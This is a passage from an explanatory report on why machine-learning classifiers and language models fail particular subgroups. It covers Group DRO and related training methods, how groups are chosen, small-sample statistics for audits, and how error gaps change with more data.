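These results are from 2020 and concern image classifiers, so they provide little direct evidence about the effect of size in today's language models. BERT's results on MultiNLI show that pretraining on general text does not by itself remove a shortcut, but those experiments used a single model size. Among the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues compared, the effect of size was milder. Hindi fell behind other languages in the larger Qwen3Guard, but the model did no worse on it than the smaller one did. That test did not cover shortcuts,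 which may behave differently from a language with little training data.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

So far the labels have been correct. If annotators misread a dialect, training will teach the model their mistakes. Suppose they mark 300 of 1,000 harmless messages in the dialect as offensive because they mistake a friendly expression for an insult. Learning to flag this expression lowers the model's training loss. On a test set of similar messages labeled by the same annotators, the model would score 100% while wrongly flagging 30% of the messages, and a model that judged every message correctly would score 70%.

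Worst-group accuracy will not reveal this kind of failure, because it depends on the same labels. It may even make the better model look like the one with the weak subgroup. Someone who understands the dialect has to check the labels.

### Training for the worst group

If the mean hides a subgroup, one response is to minimize something else. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the mean over all examples with the highest mean loss of any group:

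minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g]

The expression E[… | g] is the expected loss on an example from group g. In practice, training estimates this with the average loss over the group's training examples. In the invented case above, rule A's worst-group loss is 1.50 and rule B's is 0.40, so Group DRO would choose rule B even if the subgroup made up only 0.1% of the data.

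The 2019 algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. When the loss on a group is high, the algorithm raises that group's weight, so the next model updates count its examples more heavily. As the group improves, the other groups' weights rise relative to its own. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Group DRO hardly helped on MultiNLI at first. After long training, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with Group DRO and 65.7% without it. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so its highest group loss is as low as its average loss, and the two objectives no longer conflict. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training after three passes through the data instead of twenty. The model could then no longer fit every example, and Group DRO kept its errors from concentrating in the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy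 rose to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped at the same point.

The next table gives Liu and colleagues' comparison on both text datasets. It includes their own method, which trains a model twice.

| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Ordinary training | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| | Training twice | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |
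| CivilComments | Ordinary training | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| | Training twice | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| | Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Labeling negation is easy because a program can search for four words. For CivilComments, someone has to record every identity that each comment mentions. The method also assumes that groups don't overlap, but a comment can mention several identities. Liu and colleagues therefore used only four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity.

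Group DRO also doesn't correct wrong labels. If annotators have marked harmless dialect as offensive, it will train the model to do the same.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

Liu and colleagues' method starts from the observation that a model's own mistakes show where its shortcuts fail. They train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they make several copies of each of these examples, add them to the training set and train a second model on the result. (Other methods look for groups by clustering the data.)

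The first model misclassified 96.9% of the worst group's examples on CivilComments and 67.1% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, those examples made up only 2.2% of all its mistakes, so nearly all the extra copies were of other examples. Some of these came from other weak groups, and some may just have been hard or mislabeled. This may be why training twice lowered average accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.8 points and helped the worst group less than Group DRO did.

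The method still needs some group labels. Developers have to decide how long to train the first model and how many copies to make, and Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set. On a dataset of bird photographs, this gave 86.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 62.5% when they chose the settings by average accuracy. The validation set can be small, but someone has to know which groups to label. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes another way to use a small labeled set, in which a model trained on it predicts the groups of the remaining examples and Group DRO is then run with the predicted groups.

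Another approach replaces only the last layer of the trained network. The earlier layers turn a text into a list of features, and the last layer decides how much each feature counts toward each label. If the earlier layers already represent the meaning of the sentences as well as the presence of a negation word, changing how much these features count may be enough. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the new last layer on part of the training data that the earlier layers have not seen. A network that has memorized its training examples gets them right even when it relies on misleading features, so unseen examples are better for identifying those features. Nguyen reports that the method compares favorably with Group DRO and training twice. The only setting to choose is how to divide the data between the two stages.

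*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes a method that removes training examples instead of giving them more weight. The method estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer on each validation example. Retraining the model without each example would take too long, so the method approximates the effect from gradients. It averages these effects within each group and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It then deletes the training examples whose overall effect is harmful and retrains the model.

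On MultiNLI this gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training and 74.7% for last-layer retraining with a balanced validation set. Jain and colleagues list 72.6% for training twice and 77.7% for Group DRO, the same figures as in the earlier papers. If they took them from there, the methods did not all run under the same conditions, and a difference of one or two points between methods means little.

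A version without any group labels reached 75.0%. It looks for validation examples where the model draws on different training data than it does elsewhere, and treats them as the weak group. For MultiNLI, however, the researchers looked at several candidate divisions and picked the one that separated sentence pairs with negation from those without it, so they had to know about the shortcut even though they didn't need labels for individual examples.

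Jain and colleagues also looked at the examples their method removes. When the task was to classify faces as young or old, the most harmful groups included young people with gray hair, and many examples in these groups had labeling errors. This fits the idea that wrong labels contribute to weak subgroups. But the error they describe, platinum blond hair marked as gray, is in the hair label and not the age label the model learned from, so it is unclear how many of the errors affected training.

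### Balancing, and what the average loses

A simpler option is to balance the data, either by discarding examples from large groups or by sampling small groups more often. How well this works depends on the dataset. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, both methods raised accuracy on the worst group of the hair-color task from 45.9% to about 88%, close to Group DRO's 90.6%. On MultiNLI, they reached 67.8% and 68.4%, hardly better than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had found in 2019 that sampling all six MultiNLI groups equally was no better than ordinary training, producing 64.8% against 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that the model fit the rarest group too closely at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because it lowers a group's weight once the loss on that group is low.

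On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, works about as well as Group DRO in the worst group. Balancing the labels requires no information about identities. The result suggests that the failure comes partly from one label being rarer, and not only from the association between identities and toxicity.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the methods that help the worst group lower the average. Group DRO raised the error rate on CivilComments by half, from 7.4% to 11.1%, which is about 5,000 more errors in the test set of 133,782 comments. The group on which ordinary training did worst makes up 0.9% of the training data. If its share of the test set is similar, a gain of 12.5 points there corrects only about 150 errors. Other weak groups may gain too, but the figure of 5,000 already includes those gains. Training twice helped the worst group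 almost as much and lowered the average by only 1.5 points, so most of this loss was avoidable. Whether the rest is worth accepting depends on whom the errors affect and how much harm they do.

### Choosing the groups

All of these methods require someone to choose the groups, if only for the validation set. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that the obvious choice, the groups that show a gap, often fails.

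One study built training sets in which the cause of the gap between subgroups was known. In its version of CivilComments, toxic comments usually mentioned gender and non-toxic ones usually did not, so a model could use mentions of gender as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The shortcut gave the right label for 95% of the comments that did not mention religion and 80% of those that did. A model that used it would therefore do worse on comments that mentioned religion, although religion was not the cause. Ordinary training produced a gap of 9.5 points between the two religion groups on data with the same shortcut, but a gap of only 1.6 points between comments with and without a mention of gender. A developer who saw these figures would probably try to balance the data by religion.

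Alloula and colleagues did the same with three image datasets and then tried different groupings. The table shows results on test data without the shortcut, averaged over the four datasets and two methods, Group DRO and balanced sampling. "Visible attribute" means religion and its counterparts in the image data, and "shortcut attribute" means gender and its counterparts.

| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy across the visible attribute | Gap in points |
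|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Visible attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by the attribute that showed the gap worked no better than grouping at random. Alloula and colleagues conclude that it can be worse than doing nothing. This grouping lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, some of which tested methods that change the model's design. The 1.1-point drop in the table is smaller than the variation between training runs, so these averages mainly show that the grouping did not help.

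If comments with and without a mention of religion have equal weight, the shortcut still works for 87.5% of the examples. Even if all the weight goes to comments that mention religion, it works for 80%. To make the shortcut useless, training has to give more weight to the exceptions, such as toxic comments that don't mention gender, and this requires groups that combine gender with the label.

The groups used in training don't have to be exact. When Alloula and colleagues assigned up to 10% of the examples to the wrong group, Group DRO and balanced sampling worked nearly as well as with correct labels, and they beat ordinary training even with half of the labels wrong. In the hair-color task, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and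 37.8% for ordinary training. A rough proxy for the attribute that causes a gap can be more useful than an exact record of one that only reveals it.

These experiments are artificial, with one strong shortcut that disappears completely in the test data. They don't cover groups that are harder to learn or have worse labels. Developers also rarely know why a subgroup does badly, and Alloula and colleagues advise them to study the model's errors before choosing groups.

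The choice of groups also affects the evaluation. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested several methods on CivilComments with the usual 16 groups, then added a group for every pair of identities, such as comments that mention both Muslim and female identity, for a total of 72. Worst-group performance fell for every method, including Group DRO. Some of the drop was expected, because adding groups can't raise the lowest score and scores for small groups vary more by chance. But the 16-group score could not show how well a method did on comments that mention a particular pair of identities.

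## Why users, developers and data collectors miss the failures

Before developers can choose which groups to protect, someone has to notice that the model performs badly for a group. This could happen at several stages, from the first tests to the collection of new data, but each stage has its own obstacle.

### Too few test items

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested a classifier that uses the images, speech and on-screen text in TikTok videos to flag those unsuitable for children. They rebuilt it from a published description and ran it on 790 clips. It correctly flagged or passed 94.9% of them. The table shows how often it flagged the 200 harmless clips by mistake.

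| Language | Harmless clips | False alarms | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

The false alarm rate for clips whose language the software couldn't identify is almost twice the English rate, but it is based on only 2 false alarms among 12 harmless clips. With one fewer, the rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. The group's other 62 clips were harmful and so couldn't produce false alarms.

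A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95% of the time over many repetitions of a test with fresh items. Subasi and Chudziak used the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of items. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. With 2 false alarms in 12 clips, p can be anything from 4.7% to 44.8%. The classifier might treat these clips better than English ones, or it might flag almost half of them.

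Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which puts the observed rate in place of p under the square root. For this group it gives a range from −4.4% to 37.8%, although a rate can't be negative. It does worse when there are no errors. The classifier caught all 62 harmful clips in the group, so the simpler formula puts the miss rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval reaches 5.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared the methods on simulated tests. With 100 items, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well even on small tests. Many real subgroups have fewer than 100 items. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

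Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap. If the two groups are the same size, each needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. Telling 16.7% from 8.7% takes about 270 harmless clips per group. With the actual mix, in which English clips are more common, the test set would have to grow about sixteenfold, to 13,000 clips. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that their test had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

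Halving the gap between two groups' error rates roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 8.9% in standard English and 12.0% in AAVE. Detecting that difference would take about 1,500 questions per dialect if each dialect had its own questions. Yang's design should need fewer because it uses the same questions in both dialects. Guidance for tests with fewer than 100 items is still limited, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Its example is a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts with 30 test items.

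Developers can easily mistake a gap that isn't statistically significant for evidence of equal treatment. Subasi and Chudziak therefore also used all 790 clips to examine an earlier step, in which the software cuts off each clip's text after 64 word pieces. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the median English clip kept 76%, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

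Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to the way the software splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more word pieces per character. That is too little to explain it, because the medians imply that the typical Vietnamese text had about a third more word pieces. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text. The researchers found no significant difference in the amount of text, but this doesn't show that the amounts were equal. They also didn't test whether the lost text changes any decision.

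### No label for the group that matters

Developers need to know which group each item belongs to in order to compare groups, but most text carries no record of who wrote it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that many services don't ask users for sensitive information, or don't know in advance which groups need protection. The law may also restrict what they can collect.

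Software sometimes discards the information needed to compare subgroups. The TikTok classifier's software detects the language of each clip but doesn't save it, so Subasi and Chudziak had to change the software to keep it. They also kept the 74 clips without an identified language as a separate group. Dropping them would have removed the group with the highest observed false-alarm rate from the results. They did not guess the speakers' demographic traits, because such guesses have biases of their own.

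Even detailed records can lack the category that matters. The best evidence for this comes from medicine rather than language models. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They compared its results across 17 recorded categories, such as sex, age and type of image, and across 15 groups of similar images formed by a clustering algorithm. They formed the groups on one set of X-rays and measured accuracy on another, so the accuracy gaps between groups are not just chance patterns in the first set.

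| | Recorded categories | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Share of enlarged hearts found | 39–60% | 10–98% |

The group with 61% accuracy may not correspond to any particular kind of patient. The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and in this one the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in nearly every image, whether or not the patient had one. Without this group, the lowest accuracy among the discovered groups would be 76%, not far below that of the worst recorded category.

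Another group is more worrying. It contained a high proportion of heavy men, and the model's accuracy there was 89%, slightly above its overall accuracy of 87%. Yet the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group. Few of these patients had the condition, so missing nearly all of them hardly lowered accuracy. Sorting the patients by sex would not have revealed the problem, since the model found 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women. (The use of predictions to form the groups probably exaggerates this contrast too.)

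Bissoto and colleagues could not strongly link some of the groups they discovered to any recorded attribute, although the dataset is unusually well annotated. In one of these groups, the model found 22% of the enlarged hearts. They suggest that specialists look through the X-rays for a common feature. The size of these gaps doesn't carry over to language models, but text usually comes with far fewer recorded attributes than these X-rays, so unrecorded groups are likely to be a problem for language models too.

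### Measures of equality that hide the worst result

Developers who do have results for every group often condense them into one measure of inequality. A common choice is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. For L languages with accuracies x₁ to x_L and mean accuracy μ, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of languages) / (2L²μ)

This is the average difference in accuracy between two languages picked at random, divided by twice the mean accuracy. It is 0 when all languages have the same accuracy.

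Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) computed the index for seven models in *DEPART*. On tests of language understanding and knowledge, Qwen3.5-122B had the lowest value, 0.064. Its mean accuracy was 74.1%, but the gap between its best and worst languages averaged 36.3% of the mean, or about 27 points.

Suppose a model scores 80% in 19 languages and 50% in a twentieth. The gap is 30 points, but most pairs of languages don't include the weak one and have a difference of zero. With a mean of 78.5%, the index is only 0.018. If the developer computed it from error rates instead, it would be 0.066, because the formula would divide the same differences by a mean of 21.5%.

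The index also doesn't measure how good the model is. Sarvam-30B averaged 35.4% on the same tests and had an index of 0.110, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 52.5% and had an index of 0.118, so the much weaker model scored as slightly fairer. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that a model doing equally badly in every language would appear perfectly equal.

### What a single user can see

People whom a model serves badly may not notice, because each person sees only their own answers. Someone who asks a chatbot in Spanish how to register to vote, as in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, doesn't see the fuller answer it gives in English and is unlikely to know that a detail is missing.

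Models can also give wrong answers fluently and confidently. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) studied cases in which a classifier gives a wrong label with at least 65% confidence. Such errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of input, which the researchers call blind spots. A developer who has people review only the model's uncertain decisions will miss these errors.

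Trying another model may not expose the problem either. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that their seven models tended to do worst in the same languages.

Complaints give developers a better view, but a small group produces few of them. In the invented example from the start, 83% of the errors fall outside the weak subgroup, so even if every error led to a complaint, most complaints would be about errors outside it. In practice, people who can't recognize an error won't report it, and others may stop using the product without complaining.

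### When badly served users leave

Their departure affects the next model if developers retrain on data from current users. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the process with an equation for the number of users in each group k:

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and bₖ is the group's number of newcomers per round. Rₖ is the group's average loss, and ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The group's share of the next training set is its number of users divided by the total across all groups.

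Suppose that the share of users who leave in each round equals their error rate. If that rate stays constant, a group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals, which is bₖ, its number of newcomers per round, divided by its error rate. Take two groups with equal numbers of newcomers and error rates of 4% and 40%. The first settles at 25 times its number of newcomers and the second at 2.5 times, so the second supplies only 9% of the data. If the groups start at equal size, average accuracy rises from 78% to 92.7%, and a developer watching the average would think the model had improved, although it hasn't improved for either group.

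The error rates probably wouldn't stay constant. With less data from the second group, the next model may serve it even worse, so more of its users leave. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even when two groups start with the same size and similarly high accuracy. Random variation left one group slightly smaller, and each retrained classifier then favored the larger group a little more. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

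A simpler example of theirs shows the mechanism. A model must choose one number for two groups, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and its preferred number, and a share e^(−loss) of its users stay. When the groups are equal in size, the best choice is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, the best choice moves toward its preferred number, so its loss falls and more of its users stay. A small lead then grows by about 10% per round. Whether a real system behaves like this depends on how much an improvement for one group harms the other and how readily users leave.

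To estimate how people respond, Hashimoto and colleagues tested keyboards that suggest the next word. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 crowdworkers used one of the keyboards to copy ten tweets in one of two dialects, rated the experience and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time.

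They compared ordinary training with a method related to Group DRO that needs no group labels, because it gives more weight to any example with a high loss. In the simulation, this method raised retention in the minority group from 70% to 85% and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The equation implies that the group would eventually be twice as large if retention stayed at 85% rather than 70%. Satisfaction and retention for the majority fell slightly.

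The experiment supports the idea that the training method affects who wants to stay, but the researchers didn't observe anyone leaving. The crowdworkers copied tweets the researchers gave them, perhaps often in a dialect they don't write. People also don't always do what they say they will, and someone with no alternative may keep using a poor system.

### The blind spots of collectors

When developers collect new data from existing traffic, the data reflects who currently uses the model and underrepresents groups whose members have left. A sample can also miss a small subgroup entirely. If a subgroup writes 0.1% of all messages, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none from that subgroup.

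Another approach is adversarial collection, in which people try to write inputs that a model gets wrong. Because they look for failures directly, we might expect them to find the ones that ordinary data lack. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this in a randomized experiment where crowdworkers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some workers just wrote questions, while others tried to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a bonus for each success. Five successes on a passage could double their pay.

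Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, answered 21.9% of the questions in one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On other kinds of data, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did worse. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, it did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% with ordinary training questions and 23.5% with those that had fooled BERT.

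One likely reason is that the workers changed what they asked about. The next table shows how often some opening words appear in three sets of 1,130 questions.

| First word | Ordinary questions | Written to fool BERT | Succeeded in fooling BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

The last column includes only successful questions, so it partly reflects what BERT was good at. But the middle column, which includes failed attempts too, also has fewer questions about people and dates. Kaushik and colleagues suggest workers noticed that BERT handled these well and stopped asking them. The bonus encouraged workers to repeat what had already worked, so they could easily have missed an unusual date format that BERT misread. Workers who faced BERT also wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning, but those who faced ELECTRA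 did not.

These models are old, and a newer model would have different weaknesses, but the incentive to reuse a successful trick remains. Correcting errors doesn't solve this. Lippmann and colleagues argue that retraining on corrected errors helps only with blind spots already found. They asked people to explain a model's confident errors and imagine others, and how much this helped depended strongly on people's familiarity with the task. Collectors who don't speak a dialect may have similar trouble imagining failures in it, though the experiment didn't test that.

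Developers might instead use a language model to stand in for the missing people, but its predictions may be least accurate for the groups developers are most likely to miss. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-120B predicted the judgments of different groups. Its errors grew as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. They were also generally larger for less common racial groups. Part of the increase may be noise, because the average judgment of a narrow group is calculated from fewer people.

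## Why more data of the same kind leaves the gap

### What random sampling adds

Even if collectors avoid all these blind spots and draw new examples at random from everything people write to the model, a subgroup that writes 0.1% of the messages will supply only about 1,000 of every million examples. Doubling the sample to two million would give about 2,000 subgroup examples, but that is still 0.1% of the total, so the subgroup has the same weight in the mean loss as before.

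At an assumed 10 cents per label, labeling a million examples to get 1,000 from the subgroup would cost $100,000. Labeling only those 1,000 would cost $100, if someone could pick them out beforehand.

More data of the same kind still adds subgroup examples, so a model may get better on the subgroup even if the subgroup's share of the data stays the same. The gap closes only if error falls faster on the subgroup than on the rest of the data.

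### A learning curve for each group

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe the error of a group with the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ

n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term is the part of the error that more data can remove. α sets its size, and β sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. δ is the error floor, which remains however much data of the same kind the developer adds. All three values can differ between groups, and the formula is meant only for groups that already have a reasonable number of examples.

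A hypothetical subgroup with α = 1, β = 0.25 and δ = 0.15 has an error of 0.466 at 100 subgroup examples, 0.328 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. More data of the same kind never brings the error below 0.15. Each tenfold increase in data removes about 44% of the error above 0.15, and halving that excess takes 16 times as much data.

The next table adds everyone else, who supply 999 of every 1,000 examples. They have the same α and β, and the last two columns compare two possible floors for them.

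| Total examples | From the subgroup | Subgroup error | Gap in points if the others' floor is also 15% | Gap in points if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 46.6% | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32.8% | 14.6 | 24.6 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 25.0% | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 20.6% | 4.6 | 14.6 |

With equal floors the gap shrinks, but at every dataset size the subgroup has 5.6 times as much removable error as the others. With unequal floors the gap cannot fall below 10 points. Moving from the second row to the third takes nine million random draws, of which only 9,000 come from the subgroup. If α and β also differ between the groups, the gap can widen for a while, and Chen and colleagues show that two such learning curves can cross up to twice.

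### What one group's data does for another

This formula leaves out anything a model learns about one group from the others. A model that predicts star ratings for history books can learn from reviews of fantasy novels that "boring" usually means a low rating. Chen and colleagues found in early tests that training a separate model for each group raised error for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

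Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore add a term for the whole training set:

loss of group g ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Now n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. σ and τ set the size of the two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. If σ is zero, it makes no difference which group new examples come from. If τ is zero, only the group's own examples help.

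The two effects can be calculated exactly in a simple case where two groups follow the same linear rule with d features, except that each group has its own constant. The expected squared error for a group is then the noise in the data multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g, plus a term that grows with d/n, where n_g is the number of examples from that group and n is the total from both groups. Examples from either group help to estimate the shared rule, but only the group's own examples help to estimate its constant.

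Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, with separate exponents for each group. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, τ was practically zero, so each group depended on its own examples. For Goodreads reviews of history and fantasy books, both terms mattered.

These fits are unstable. The fitted floor is 0.41 for history and almost zero for fantasy, but the fantasy estimate has a standard deviation of 0.72. The fantasy curve also has a p of only 0.020, so ten times as many fantasy reviews would shrink the term that depends on the amount of data by less than 5%. That term behaves like a floor over any realistic range, so the two genres may differ much less than their fitted floors do.

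A developer who uses such curves to plan a much larger collection can make large errors. Rolf and colleagues simulated this by drawing ten random pilot samples of 5,000 reviews each and using each sample to choose the mix of genres for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across the samples.

Their formula implies, without needing precise estimates, that if the groups differ only in size, sampling them in proportion to the population isn't the best way to lower even the average loss. A small group has few examples, so each new one lowers its loss by more than a new example would lower a large group's. With p = 0.25, as in the invented case, the best share for a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population would be about 0.4% of the sample.

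### Noise, bias and variance

The floor in a learning curve can have several causes. To separate them, Chen and colleagues divide a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available information would make. Bias is the error from the difference between that best prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is the error from how much the model's predictions change from one training set to another.

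Suppose half of the people who write a certain sentence in a review give the book 3 stars and the other half give it 5. The best prediction is 4 stars, which is always off by 1, so the noise in squared error is 1. Half of the possible training sets produce a model that predicts 3.4, and the other half produce one that predicts 3.8. The typical prediction is 3.6, so the bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The expected squared error is 1.20. (When an answer is simply right or wrong, the sum needs extra weights, because variance can help when the typical prediction is wrong.)

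The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

More examples reduce variance because the model depends less on which ones happened to be in the training set. Variance is often high for small groups, so new examples can help them considerably.

Reducing bias, the error that comes from a model being too simple, requires a different model. A model that gives each word a fixed number of points can't learn that "not" reverses the meaning of the next word, however many reviews it trains on. If one group uses phrases like "not bad" more often, the model will do worse on that group's reviews until the developer replaces it with a more flexible one.

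Reducing errors caused by noise requires additional information about each case. "That's sick" is praise from some writers and a complaint from others. A classifier given only these two words can't determine which is meant, but it might if it were also given the rest of the conversation.

The floor δ consists of the noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error on both only if it gets more information or does worse than it could on at least one of them. Their analysis leaves aside biased labels, which more data from the same annotators won't correct.

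### Tests on reviews, incomes and hospital notes

Chen and colleagues tried out these ideas on 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 82% about books by men and 18% about books by women. Their models predicted the star rating from the 5,000 most frequent words. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Always guessing the average rating would give an error of about 1.0.

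When Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set without changing the mix, the errors for men and women both fell, but the difference between them remained. The fitted error floors were almost equal, at 0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women, so the researchers infer that noise explains little of the gap. But floors this low would mean that a model with enough training data could predict ratings almost perfectly, even though two readers can write much the same review and give different numbers of stars. The researchers also warn that floors are hard to estimate from limited data. The evidence that the gap persisted over the sizes they tested is much stronger than the evidence about its cause.

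Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. With a linear model, the error for books by women fell far below both the error for books by men and the error the random forest had achieved on the full data. They conclude that collecting more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap.

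The experiment supports the idea that reviews of books by women are valuable, but it didn't test a larger collection of them. The full training set already had about 1,939. The researchers reached an equal mix by leaving out most of the reviews of books by men, and they also switched to a different kind of model. A developer who wanted the same balance without discarding anything would need about 6,700 more reviews of books by women.

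In another test, which used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, more data of the same kind did narrow a gap. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men, and this difference shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The difference was 6 points in the main results and would be about 4 points with unlimited data, according to the fitted curves. The model also wrongly classified more men than women as high earners, by about 8 points, and according to the curves this gap would stay the same.

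Some of the remaining difference may come from missing information. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing these occupations into narrower categories, since the recorded details may explain men's salaries better than women's.

The third test used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die in the hospital. Group size did not determine accuracy. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only about 3% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers estimated that more notes would not help. They recommend adding other information, such as laboratory results.

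A flat learning curve is a good reason to stop collecting the same kind of data, but it doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from noise or bias. The model in this test used only word counts from the notes. A model that could interpret whole sentences might have lowered the error without any laboratory results.

Despite these exceptions, Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more samples is often enough to make predictions fairer without reducing accuracy. Their advice includes collecting data for one group in particular, so it is compatible with the persistent gap in the review experiment, but it depends on such data being available. Eight years later, Chen was more cautious. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) write that developers have usually already exhausted the data from their original source and must then use other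 sources, which can make a model less accurate for some subgroups.

### Gaps as language models grow

All these tests used fairly small models trained for one task. Developers of large language models usually increase the amount of text and the size of the model together. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects gaps by training 255 models, 85 on each of three large text collections. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, ranged from 10^18 to 10^20. At each level, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text.

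They describe the loss on each kind of test text as E(F) = αF^(−β), where F is the compute. Dividing a group's loss by that of a comparison group gives

G(F) = E_group(F) / E_comparison(F) = γF^(Δβ)

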